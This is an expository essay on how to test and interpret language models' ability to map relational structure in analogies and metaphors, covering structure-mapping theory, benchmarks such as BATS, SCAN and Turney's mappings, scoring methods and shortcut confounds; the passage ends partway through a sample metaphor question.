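# Testing whether language models can map relational structure between distant domains, and how to read the results

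## What a distant analogy is and what a test of one must show

An analogy compares two things by how their parts relate. A well-known one compares the atom to the solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. An electron looks nothing like a planet, but the same pattern of relations holds on both sides. The familiar side is called the source, and the side it helps to explain is called the target.

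Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text and easily complete analogies like this one, but their success doesn't show how they do it. A model might match the parts by comparing the relations on the two sides, or it might just follow links between words, since "electron" and "nucleus" often appear together. Telling these apart requires a clear idea of what comparing relations involves, and the atom is a good example.

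The atom here is Ernest Rutherford's model, in which light electrons orbit a heavy nucleus. Quantum physics has since replaced it. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) described both systems in a notation borrowed from logic. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as YELLOW(sun). A relation is a statement about two or more objects, such as REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, for example by stating that one fact causes another.

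| | Solar system (source) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | sun, planet | nucleus, electron |
| Attributes | the sun is yellow, hot and huge | the nucleus is tiny |
| Relations | the sun attracts the planet; the planet revolves around the sun; the sun is more massive than the planet; the sun is hotter than the planet | the nucleus attracts the electron; the electron revolves around the nucleus; the nucleus is more massive than the electron |
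| Higher-order relation | the attraction causes the revolving | (not yet known) |

The correspondences follow from the relations alone, regardless of what the objects look like. In the solar system the planet revolves around the sun, and in the atom the electron revolves around the nucleus. Pairing the objects that fill the same role matches planet with electron and sun with nucleus. The other relations can then be used to check this pairing. "The sun attracts the planet" becomes "the nucleus attracts the electron", which is true, and the nucleus is also more massive than the electron, as the sun is more massive than the planet. The opposite pairing fails because the nucleus would have to revolve around the electron and weigh less than it.

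### Structure-mapping theory

Gentner turned this procedure into a general account of how people interpret analogies. According to structure-mapping theory, people discard the attributes of the source's objects and try to keep the relations. When they cannot keep every relation, they choose the ones that form a connected system.

Counting shared features doesn't measure how good an analogy is. Gentner points out that 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, but 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400. All that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

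The preference for connected systems, which Gentner calls systematicity, explains why people leave some true relations behind. The sun is more massive than the planet, and it is also hotter. Both statements have the same form, but only the one about mass carries over to the atom. Mass bears on everything else in the system: if the planet outweighed the sun, the sun would circle the planet. Temperature has no such connections. Gentner expresses the connections as equations. Write M and A for the mass and acceleration of the central body, m and a for those of the orbiting one, and R for the distance between them. The solar system then obeys

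F = GMm/R² = ma = MA

and the atom, with charges Q and q, obeys

F = −Qq/R² = ma = MA.

The equations also show that a term can have more than one correct partner. *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (Turney, 2008) lists seven correspondences for this analogy, including gravity with electromagnetism and mass with charge. Mass corresponds to charge where it sets the strength of the pull, but where it sets how much a body accelerates under the pull, it corresponds to mass in the atom. A test that asked for the partner of mass without offering a list of options would have to accept both answers.

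Matches should also be one-to-one, so that each part of the source has at most one partner in the target and vice versa. In 1983 this appeared only in a footnote, as a description of most explanatory analogies, but later versions of the theory made it a firm constraint. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) summarises it together with a second constraint, parallel connectivity, which requires anyone who matches two statements to also match the things those statements are about. Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard are less strict and treat one-to-one matching as a preference that other considerations can outweigh, as *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) explains.

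Analogies are useful because people usually know more about the source than about the target. Suppose a student knows that the nucleus attracts the electron and that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but has never connected the two facts. In the solar system, the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it. Replacing "sun" with "nucleus" and "planet" with "electron" gives the student a new claim about the atom, that the nucleus's attraction causes the electron to revolve around it. Gentner's other example compares heat to water. Water flows out of a punctured vessel, so heat should flow out of a house with a hole in it.

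Conclusions of this sort are only candidates and can be false. Planets attract one another, so by the same substitution electrons should attract one another, but they repel. A tester can still learn more by asking for an inference than by asking for a list of pairs, provided the target is unfamiliar enough that the solver could not already know the answer.

### Near and far, analogous and not

Two sides that share relations can also look alike. Another star with planets matches our solar system in attributes as well as relations, which Gentner calls literal similarity. Surface similarity and relational similarity can vary separately, so they combine in four ways. Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) call these combinations near and far analogies and near and far disanalogies in *ARN*, and built a benchmark of short stories around them.

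An analogy might start from a story in which a gardener cuts a rose bush back hard in winter, and in summer it flowers better than ever. The story's relational core is that giving up a part makes the rest thrive.

| | Shares the relational core | Lacks the relational core |
|---|---|---|
| Much surface similarity | **Near analogy.** A gardener thins the young apples on a tree, and the ones left grow larger. | **Near disanalogy.** A gardener borrows a saw in winter to cut back a rose bush, and in summer the neighbour asks for it back. |
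| Little surface similarity | **Far analogy.** A publisher drops half its titles, and the remaining ones sell better than the whole list did. | **Far disanalogy.** A ferry waits for the fog to lift and docks an hour late. |

Gentner calls the near disanalogy a "mere appearance" match and the far disanalogy an anomaly ("Coffee is like the solar system"). Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, similarly describe far analogical reasoning as reasoning between domains that look dissimilar but share deep relational structure. Distance is a matter of degree. The apple tree is closer to the rose bush than a vineyard would be, so whoever writes a test has to decide where to draw the line between near and far.

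The table shows which comparisons are worth putting in a test. If a solver has to say whether the apple story or the ferry story matches the rose bush story, a correct choice reveals little, because the apple story is the better match in both surface and structure. A choice between the publisher story and the borrowed saw story reveals more. The publisher story is the better match in structure, but a solver going by gardeners and roses will choose the saw story.

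A lower score on far analogies does not by itself show that a solver cannot map relations. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* that people use the same alignment process for ordinary similarity and analogy. Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that people, too, find the mapping easier when corresponding objects look alike and harder when non-corresponding objects look alike. A score below chance on items like the publisher and the saw is more telling, because it suggests that the solver is choosing by surface similarity.

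### The stages of an analogy

Mapping is the core of analogy, but analogy involves other stages too. The solver has to represent each domain by deciding what its objects and relations are, and has to retrieve a source from memory unless one is supplied. After mapping, the solver draws inferences and judges whether they hold up. Petersen and colleagues stress that these stages overlap and affect one another.

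Representation matters because the same facts can be described in several ways. The solar system has eight planets and a hydrogen atom has one electron, so a solver cannot match them one-to-one without first grouping the planets into a single item. Petersen and colleagues call such adjustments re-representation. They also note that a person who has stored the solar system in memory as a "gravitationally-bound system" may never think of the atom, but would be more likely to if they had stored it as a "central force system".

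People do badly at retrieving distant analogies from memory. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who gave participants scenarios that paralleled popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants drew on the film, compared with 30% when it did not, even though they had seen the film in both cases.

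Gentner judges an inference by whether it fits the structure of the mapping and is consistent with what is known about the target. If the solver has a goal, the inference should also be relevant to it. The claim that electrons attract one another fits the structure but is false, because electrons repel one another.

Tests differ in which of these stages they cover. If a test supplies both domains and the solver only has to pair their elements, it doesn't measure retrieval. A multiple-choice test doesn't require the solver to produce an answer. A wrong answer can also come from a stage the tester didn't intend to measure. For example, a model that has never learned what a publisher's list is will miss the match with the rose bush, however well it can map.

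### Metaphor

Many metaphors are compressed analogies. Gentner observes that when Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he means that she appears above him and brings him hope, not that she is yellow, hot or gaseous. Other metaphors, such as "She's a giraffe" for a tall woman, convey a single attribute. A metaphor test with many items of this second kind is a poor measure of relational mapping.

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that everyday speech relies on established mappings between domains. English speakers attack positions, defend claims and win or lose arguments, so they understand arguing partly as war. They also spend, waste, budget and invest time as if it were money. On this view, the metaphor is part of the concept itself, and the wording follows from it.

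Critics have questioned whether the phrases come from a single source. The essay *Argument is War* traces them to a field of related concepts, any of which can be used to describe the others. Chess players also attack, defend, plan strategies and win, so an answer key that accepts only war as the source may be too strict.

Everyday metaphors are another problem for testers. If Lakoff and Johnson are right, people ordinarily talk about argument in the vocabulary of war, so a model will often have seen the two together. Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models*, built a dataset that pairs "debater" with "combatant" and "criticize" with "attack". They reason that words from such distant domains seldom occur together, so a model has to transfer relations to get the pairs right. That is plausible for planets and electrons,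 but much less so for "criticize" and "attack", which newspapers commonly use as near-synonyms.

### Where the representations come from

The main objection to structure-mapping theory is that it starts only after someone has described both domains in logical statements. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program built on the theory in the 1980s, takes two lists of these statements as input. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the program pairs relations that have the same name, pairs the objects that fill the same slots, assembles the pairs into consistent sets, and gives the highest scores to sets with deeply connected relations. For the solar system, a human had to type in a dozen statements about mass, attraction, temperature, gravity and what causes what.

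Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that no separate module could supply such representations ready-made, because perceiving a situation and reasoning about it are inseparable. The criticism has force because a programmer who writes "revolve-around" on both sides of an analogy has already noticed the likeness that the program then finds. Mitchell adds an example that is hard to code neatly, in which Joe Biden once called himself a bridge to a future generation of leaders. If the Golden Gate Bridge is coded as a relation among three things (the bridge and the land on either side) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two, the program cannot match them.

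Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, was the constructive reply. It solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, then pqrs should change to pqrt, by the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". For ssrrqqpp the same rule gives ssrrqqpq, which most people would find wooden. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, trace a run of the program on this harder string:

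1. Copycat starts with bare letters. Many small pieces of code, chosen partly at random, look for local structure, and they bind the doubled letters into groups.
2. Other pieces of code notice that the groups run backwards through the alphabet, and try out correspondences with abc.
3. A network of concepts records how close one idea is to another. It allows "letter" to give way to "group" and "successor" to "predecessor", which the two researchers call conceptual slippage.
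4. The rule becomes "replace the rightmost group by its predecessor", and the answer is ssrrqqoo. Other runs often end in ttrrqqpp.

The comparison with abc helps to determine how Copycat describes the second string, so that representing and mapping proceed together.

Forbus and colleagues replied that the inputs to their engine also contained irrelevant and misleading statements, some of them produced by other programs. They also saw no reason why two processes that take turns must be one process. Mitchell acknowledges that Copycat has limits too: its designers built the concept network by hand, and the program receives both situations instead of finding one in memory. According to *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024), nobody has applied Copycat successfully outside artificial domains such as letter strings.

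Language models are interesting here because they take ordinary words as input, without a list of the relevant relations. In Musker and colleagues' puzzles, the relevant fact about a dog is sometimes that it is a four-legged mammal and sometimes that it is the adult form of a puppy, and the solver has to work out which. Such a test covers representation as well as mapping, as Copycat's designers wanted, but for an open range of concepts.

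### Lexical association and embedding similarity

A model that learns from text can also reach correct answers through lexical association, a link between words that comes from their use together. Turney's method is based on the assumption that two terms have a significant relation if and only if they tend to occur within a few words of each other in a large body of text.

An embedding turns a word or a longer text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar uses end up with vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

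cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Dog" and "wolf" will score high. So will the rose bush and the borrowed saw, which is exactly the trouble with using embedding similarity to recognise an analogy.

Embeddings do capture some relations. In a famous demonstration from 2013, subtracting "man" from the vector for "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". According to Czinczoll and colleagues, the method later turned out to fail for most kinds of relation and to work poorly when the two halves of the analogy were far apart in meaning.

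Turney reports results on 374 multiple-choice analogies from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Methods that compared the words one by one (mason with carpenter, stone with wood) scored 35% at best, which is better than guessing. A method that compared the relation within each pair scored 56%, close to the human average of 57%. This method counted the phrases that join two words in a large body of text, such as "X causes Y" or "Y from X", and had no way of mapping a system of relations. A program can therefore match the average test-taker on four-term analogies using statistics about pairs of words, so success on them is weak evidence of structure mapping.

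### What else can produce a right answer

A correct answer is evidence of mapping to the extent that it depends on the relations. The solver's answer should change if a tester changes the relations but keeps the surface the same, and should stay the same if the tester swaps in unlike objects that stand in the same relations. A solver can also reach a correct answer in several other ways that don't meet this requirement.

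Association is the most obvious shortcut. An item might read "planet is to sun as electron is to what?" and offer nucleus, violin and Tuesday. A solver who never saw the words "planet" and "sun" would still choose nucleus. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports a 2023 finding that language models did about as well on such items as children aged 7 to 12, but largely because of the association between the third term and the answer. Those models are now outdated, and Musker and colleagues have since found that more capable ones match people on several harder tasks, but any solver can still use the shortcut. A tester can make the shortcut less useful by adding distractors such as "proton" and "charge", which are also close to "electron", and can measure reliance on it by deleting the first pair and seeing whether the score drops.

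A model may also answer correctly because it remembers the analogy. Textbooks have spelled out the analogy between the atom and the solar system for generations, so although it is a good illustration, it is a poor test item. Published test sets can have the same problem. Turney published twenty sets of correspondences in 2008, and Czinczoll and colleagues included all of them in their 2022 dataset, so a current model could have read the answers. Gentner considers it a key question whether the GPT models succeeded on analogies simply by finding the answers in their training data. Remembering an analogy does not rule out understanding it, since many people first learned about the atom at school through the comparison with the solar system. But a correct answer to a remembered analogy cannot show whether the model understands it, so the tester needs analogies that nobody has written down before.

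Finally, the form of an item can reveal the answer. In RAVEN, a collection of 70,000 visual puzzles, the solver completes a grid of figures by choosing one of eight options. Its creators made each wrong option by altering one attribute of the right one, so the right option shares the most with all the others. Mitchell recounts how Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on the options alone, without the grid. It chose correctly about 90% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and about 84% for college students who saw the whole puzzle. Tests made of words can have the same fault when the wrong options are altered versions of the correct answer. In puzzles that match words to symbols, Musker and colleagues guard against a related fault by deleting the words. Anyone shown only "C C C", "c c c" and "C C" can guess that "c c" comes next without knowing that the puzzle was about squares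 and circles.

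## Testing word-by-word correspondences between two domains

The shortest test of analogy has four terms and the form "A is to B as C is to what?", often written A:B::C:D. The solver has to find a D that relates to C as B relates to A. Two examples are "France is to Paris as Germany is to what?" and "planet is to sun as electron is to what?" Some versions offer a list of options and others leave the answer open. In longer tests, the solver gets two lists of terms, one from each domain, and has to pair every term with one from the other list.

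### Four terms and a parallelogram

The 2013 demonstration with "king" and "queen" came from Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. Their vector-offset method computes

D ≈ B − A + C

and answers with the word whose vector lies closest to the result. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the idea. Let France sit at (1, 1), Paris at (1, 3) and Germany at (4, 1). Subtracting France from Paris leaves (0, 2), the step from a country to its capital. Adding that step to Germany gives (4, 3), and if Berlin is the nearest word to that point, the program answers Berlin. The four points form a parallelogram, a picture of analogy that the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson had proposed in 1973.

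Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, describe two problems other researchers found with the method. The computed point is often closest to one of the three words in the question, so the program reaches the right answer only because it excludes those words first. The right answer also tends to be predictable from how similar the three given words are to one another. If Paris and France have similar vectors, the step between them is short and the search stays close to Germany. Berlin is already one of Germany's close neighbours, so the program can find it without having captured what a capital is.

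### Capitals and word endings

The standard collection of such items is the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Anna Gladkova and colleagues released in 2016. It has about 98,000 examples split evenly across 40 relations. Some relations are grammatical (walk and walked), and others concern meaning or general knowledge (a country and its capital, an animal and its sound). Gladkova and colleagues found that the word embeddings of the time were reliable only on inflections, the endings that mark features such as tense and number.

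A high score on BATS is weak evidence that a model can map between distant domains. France and Germany are both countries, and Paris and Berlin are both cities, so a solver can pair them correctly by matching like with like. Texts also state the relation outright, as in "Paris is the capital of France", and a solver may need only the spelling for items on word endings. Most importantly, each item has a single relation. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, a pairing has to fit the orbiting, the attraction and the masses at once, but a question about capitals has no other relations that could show a pairing was wrong.

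### Turney's twenty mappings

In 2008 Turney wrote twenty problems that test whole systems of correspondences. Each problem has two lists of five to nine terms, and the solver must give every term on the first list exactly one partner on the second. Ten of the problems are scientific analogies from a book by Holyoak and Thagard, and ten are everyday metaphors from Lakoff and Johnson. Turney's instructions used the example of a horse and a car, in which legs go with wheels, hay with gasoline, the brain with the driver, and dung with exhaust. In the problem on war and argument, soldier goes with debater, weapon with logic, and "attacks" with "criticizes".

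Twenty-two of Turney's colleagues completed all the problems. On average they chose the intended partner for 87.6% of the terms, and at least half of them agreed with him on each of the 140 pairs.

His program scored 91.5%. It used a simplified form of the phrase-counting method that he had applied to the SAT questions. From 50 billion words of web text, it calculated how similar the relation between two terms on the first list was to the relation between two terms on the second. It then tried every possible mapping between the lists, 5,040 of them for a problem with seven terms, and kept the one with the highest total

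score(M) = Σ sim(aᵢ : aⱼ, M(aᵢ) : M(aⱼ)),

where M(a) is the partner of a, and the sum runs over all pairs of terms on the first list. Each term enters the sum together with every other term, so a change to one partner affects the score of the whole mapping.

Turney tested whether this interdependence helps. He drew 200 random sets of three terms from the problems and had the program match them, first on their own and then together with the other terms in the problem. Accuracy rose from 93.3% to 97.3%. A program that compared words one by one did not improve with the extra terms.

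The problems also contain clues that have nothing to do with analogy. Intended partners always belong to the same word class, and at least seven pairs consist of the same word twice, such as oxygen with oxygen. In the war problem, verb forms alone are enough to pair "destroy" with "refute", "fighting" with "arguing" and "attacks" with "criticizes". That leaves four nouns to match, with 24 possible mappings instead of 5,040. A method that used only word classes and identical words got 44.8% of the terms right, while guessing would get about one in seven. New problems could avoid these clues by using terms of a single word class and not repeating a word across the two lists.

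### Why a mapping should be scored whole

Suppose a solver matches five terms to five others at random. Each term has a one in five chance of getting its correct partner, so on average one of the five is right. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible mappings, which divide as follows.

| Correct pairs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mappings out of 120 | 44 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

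Someone guessing how to match five terms with five partners gets at least one pair right in 76 of the 120 possible matchings, and all five right in only one. Getting exactly four right is impossible, because the fifth term would have only its own partner left.

Counting single pairs also gives credit to solvers who have misunderstood the analogy. Someone who matches "weapon" with "acceptance" and "defeat" with "logic", but gets the rest of the war problem right, scores five out of seven, or 71%, even though this mapping treats acceptance as the debater's weapon and logic as a form of defeat. Turney's program got 91.5% of the terms right but only 15 of the 20 mappings completely right. His volunteers got about two thirds of the mappings completely right.

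When answers are scored as a whole, one doubtful pair can make an otherwise good answer count as wrong. In the problem on money and time, only half the volunteers matched "cheap" with "quick", and only 9 of the 22 matched every pair as Turney intended. A tester should try the answer key on people first, then drop the pairs they disagree on or accept more than one answer for them. Reporting both the whole-answer and per-pair scores shows whether a solver gets a few pairs wrong or fails to map the system at all.

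### The SCAN dataset

Czinczoll and colleagues built their Scientific and Creative Analogy dataset (SCAN) on Turney's work. They took over his twenty mappings and added 2 scientific and 43 metaphorical ones, which makes 65. Metaphor experts worked out the correspondences for the new metaphors. This is their mapping for argument and war:

| Argument (target) | War (source) |
|---|---|
| debater | combatant |
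| topic | battleground |
| claim | position |
| criticize | attack |
| rhetoric | maneuver |

The 65 mappings yield 449 test items. Each item names the two domains and one term, and the model must supply the matching term. The template is "If A is like B, then C is like D", so the correct completion of "If argument is like war, then debater is like" is "combatant". Unlike Turney's volunteers, the model has no list to choose from.

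Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Czinczoll and colleagues checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the ten tokens that a model rated most likely. If a model splits "battleground" into "battle" and "ground", then "battle" is enough, so a model that would have gone on to write "battleship" also gets credit. A reasonable synonym, such as "soldier" for "combatant", doesn't count unless the answer key lists it as an alternative.

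The score is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). An item earns 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's list, and 0 if the answer is not in the top ten. If a model ranks the right answer first, second and fifth on three items and misses it on a fourth, its MRR is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 0) / 4 = 0.425.

The same MRR can describe quite different performances. A model would score .044 if it ranked the right answer first on 4.4% of items, or tenth on 44% of items, and missed the rest.

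### What SCAN found in 2022

Czinczoll and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-2, BERT and a multilingual version of BERT, all very small by current standards. They also tested GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, with the vector-offset method. Then they trained the language models on part of BATS and tested them again on the held-out part of BATS and all of SCAN.

| MRR | BATS | SCAN | SCAN, scientific | SCAN, metaphors | BATS after training | SCAN after training |
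|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | .099 | .022 | .099 | .006 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | .098 | .057 | .073 | .054 | .384 | .022 |
| BERT | .207 | .044 | .092 | .034 | .592 | .019 |
| Multilingual BERT | .205 | .041 | .088 | .031 | .499 | .020 |

BERT scored .207 on BATS but only .044 on SCAN, and no model got most of the terms right in any mapping. Including a solved example in the prompt did not help on SCAN. Training BERT on BATS nearly tripled its BATS score, to .592, but cut its SCAN score by more than half.

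Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that BATS and SCAN contain different kinds of analogy. Their results show that skill at BATS does not carry over to SCAN, but this is not evidence that SCAN measures mapping, because a small model trained for hours on word endings and capitals may become worse at everything else. SCAN's scientific items are also less demanding than they look. GloVe had the best score on them, although it has one fixed vector per word and cannot work out how the parts of a system fit together.

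People and models also did better on different kinds of analogy. Turney's volunteers scored higher on metaphors (90.7%) than on science analogies (84.6%), and he suspected this was because everyday language already contains the metaphors. The 2022 models scored higher on science. The comparison is loose because SCAN has many more metaphors than Turney's set and requires open answers.

### Does rare co-occurrence force a mapping?

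SCAN claims that its paired words rarely co-occur, so a model must transfer relations to match them. This is doubtful for more pairs than "criticize" and "attack". "Position" is already an ordinary English word for a claim. Another SCAN mapping, from biological viruses to malicious code, pairs "virus" with "malware" and "infection" with "installation", but people have talked about viruses infecting computers for decades. These metaphors are conventional, meaning that they are part of ordinary vocabulary, so a model can learn the pairs as facts about English. "Topic" and "battleground" are a better test because the pairing is less conventional. The famous scientific analogies have a similar problem, because textbook explanations put words like "nucleus" and "sun" in the same paragraph.

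If terms from two domains rarely occur together, a solver has one less shortcut, but it could still succeed using word statistics within each domain. Turney's program shows that this is possible even without any text that connects the domains. It used only phrases that joined two terms from the same domain, and never searched for text that connected planets with electrons. It did compare relations, so it carried out a kind of mapping, but its only evidence was phrase counts.

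If a model completes "criticize is like" with "attack" when war hasn't been mentioned, the item tests vocabulary. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025) by deleting the first pair from 855 four-term analogies taken from a Dutch learning site for children. Each item had five options, all associated with the third term. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86% of the full items correctly, and 60% when it saw only the third term and the options. Adults scored 57% with the same partial information, so the weakness is largely in the items.

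Johnson and colleagues then removed the items each model had solved from C alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80% with the full question on its 343 remaining items, while 12-year-olds scored 44% on the same items. GPT-4o scored 76% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73% on their own remaining items. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association. The scores with C alone fit that conclusion, but a model that solves 80% of the items it could not solve by association must be making good use of the first pair. Greater distance between the two pairs lowered most models' scores but had no significant effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

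### Later models

Nobody seems to have rerun SCAN with a model from 2025 or 2026, so its low scores cannot be assumed to hold for current models. *Beneath Surface Similarity* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced its nearest successor, SCAR, a benchmark of 400 scientific analogies from 13 fields. Models must match the concepts of one system to those of another, with about four pairs per analogy. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had difficulty with it in 2023, although GPT-4 was very good at ordinary word analogies.

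*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) uses that result to argue that a model may know the comparison between the atom and the solar system from its training data but still rely on shallow matching when an analogy is new. The distinction is sound, but the evidence for failure comes from GPT-4, which newer models had long surpassed by the time the paper appeared.

Newer models are strong on four-term analogies. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, gave the 374 SAT questions to several models, and GPT-4o scored far above the human average. They then built 1,210 harder questions in which all four options are defensible. In one, the model must choose the best match to Washington and the United States from the capitals and countries of South Korea, Comoros, Saint Vincent and Canada. Under one answer key, the correct pair is the one that shares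 the most important relations with the first. GPT-4.1 agreed with this key on about 30% of the questions, when guessing would give 25%. It agreed on about 42% with another key, under which the correct pair is the most typical example of the relation.

Das and Balke read this as a preference for familiar pairs over relational structure, but their answer key is open to dispute. Its answer to the Washington question is Seoul, while GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa. Ottawa is arguably the closer match because, like Washington, it is a capital but not its country's largest city, whereas Seoul is South Korea's largest. Das and Balke also calculated the key from relations that language models had proposed and ranked. A score of 30% could therefore be due to faults in the key as easily as in the model.

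Liu and colleagues had people rate the answers instead of scoring them against a fixed key. Six recent models, including GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, completed 846 four-term analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. Raters then judged, on a seven-point scale, how well the relation between C and D matched the one between A and B. On average, they rated the models' answers higher than people's, by 0.18 points for GPT-5-mini. Much of that lead came from some people's weak answers. When only the most frequent answers from models and people were compared, no model scored higher than people.

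Their analysis also separates association with C from the relation between A and B. They ranked about 2.2 million words by closeness to C alone and found 89% of the models' answers in the top 0.1%. Ranking by the vector-offset rule put 86% there. So C alone narrows down the answer a great deal, for people as well as models. But a good fit to the parallelogram explained why raters preferred the models' answers, while closeness to C did not. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", models offered "shock", which raters liked better than "chaos", the best human answer.

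These results make it likely that current models would do far better on SCAN than BERT did, but they don't show how often such a model would get a whole mapping right between two domains that nobody has compared before. To find out, a tester could write new mappings, give the model both lists in shuffled order, and count only complete solutions. More recent work has tended to test other abilities. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each write ten analogies for every source sentence, and some of those sentences came from a set of 262 metaphoric analogies. The variety of a model's analogies does not show whether it can match two given systems.

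### Analogies in literary texts

All these tests supply the terms of the analogy. A reader of literature has to find them in the prose, and the writer may leave some unstated. *Automatic Extraction of Metaphoric Analogies from Literary Texts* (Boisson, Siddique and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 204 short passages that each contain a four-term analogy. Samuel Butler, for instance, compares books on a shelf to imprisoned souls. Books are to the shelf as souls are to a prison, but Butler never mentions the prison. George Eliot writes of an election at which the foxes take a sincere interest in prolonging the lives of the poultry, and leaves the reader to infer the candidates and the voters.

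The model received a passage and one of the four terms, labelled with its role, and had to return the other three, each in its correct role. The prompt also contained seven solved examples. Boisson and colleagues counted a term as correct if its main noun matched the answer key.

| Model | Single terms correct | All stated terms correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 61% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 75% | 58% |
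| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 55% | 34% |

Here too, scoring the whole analogy lowers the result considerably. Part of the difficulty is assigning words to the right roles. GPT-3.5 picked out the right words 77% of the time when Boisson and colleagues ignored where it put them, but only 62% of the time when they counted placement. For GPT-4 the gap was smaller, 83% against 77%. Placing the words correctly requires a mapping, whereas a model can find the important nouns mostly by reading the text.

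Experts also had trouble agreeing on whole analogies. Five annotators labelled 20 of the passages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was .68 for single terms and .42 for complete analogies. Three students without the relevant training gave up on the task. The answer key was also too strict in places. For Shakespeare's line about all the world being a stage, GPT-4 lost points for answering "people" and "actors" where the key had "men and women" and "players".

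The unstated terms are more revealing, because the model cannot copy them from the passage. One passage compares written laws, which catch only the poor and weak, to spiders' webs. The missing term is what the webs catch. In one of its runs, GPT-4 suggested "small insects", which human judges gave the full two points. Mixtral 8×22B suggested "spiders" and got none. Over 50 passages, GPT-4 averaged 1.21 points out of 2 and Mixtral 0.75, although the two were almost level at extracting stated terms. Boisson and colleagues acknowledge that these passages were probably in the models' training data. Famous lines often have published explanations, so even a well-chosen missing term may have appeared in that data.

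## Testing whether a model understands a metaphor

Most metaphor tests ask what a metaphor means without stating which of its terms match. A test might give the sentence "She attacked his argument" and accept "She criticized his argument" as correct. A model can answer this correctly just by knowing the dictionary meaning of "attack", and dictionary meanings are also enough to answer many of SCAN's metaphor items.

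### Conventional and novel metaphors

Readers have to work out what a novel metaphor means because, unlike a conventional one such as "attacking an argument", it has no established figurative sense. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) gives the example of "the arrested water", where a dictionary helps much less.

*The career of metaphor* (Bowdle and Gentner, 2005) describes how novel metaphors can become conventional. Their earlier paper, *Metaphor Comprehension*, gives the example "Science is a glacier". "Glacier" has a literal sense, a large body of ice spreading over land, but no figurative one. Someone who hears the metaphor for the first time has to compare science with real glaciers, and may notice that both advance slowly but steadily. If people then start calling lawsuits and reforms glaciers too, the word gains a second meaning, "anything that progresses slowly but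 steadily". Later readers can put science directly into that category without thinking about ice. Bowdle and Gentner call this a shift from comparison to categorization.

If they are right, only novel metaphors can test mapping. Even their example is a doubtful test item, because "glacial" already means "very slow" and a model could use that meaning to interpret the metaphor.

Jones and Estes (2006) dispute this account in *Roosters, Robins, and Alarm Clocks*. They argue that aptness, meaning how well the source describes the target, matters rather than how conventional the metaphor is. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, summarise a third view, that all metaphors are statements about categories. "My job is a jail" puts the job in a category of confining things and gives it only the relevant properties of that category.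 If people can understand new metaphors this way, without lining up two systems of relations, then a model's correct reading of one wouldn't show that the model had mapped relations.

Novel metaphors are also hard to identify, even for human annotators. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) found that word frequency predicted people's novelty ratings better than surprisal, a measure of how unlikely a word is in its context according to a language model. They tested eight sizes of the Pythia model at 154 stages of training. A tester who uses high surprisal instead of human judgment to select metaphors may therefore end up with rare words rather than new mappings. It is safer to check whether a dictionary lists the figurative sense and whether the phrase already appears online.

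### Four questions about one metaphor

One invented metaphor is "The receptionist is the director's snow fence." A snow fence is a fence with gaps that stands in a field, upwind of a road. The wind slows as it blows through and drops its snow just beyond the fence, so the drift forms in the field and the road stays clear. The snow corresponds to complaints, the road to the director, and the drift to the complaints that pile up at the front desk.

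A multiple-choice question could offer four readings:

- Complaints lose their force at the front desk and collect there.
- The receptionist is cold towards visitors.
- The receptionist works near the entrance.
- The receptionist passes every complaint straight to the director.

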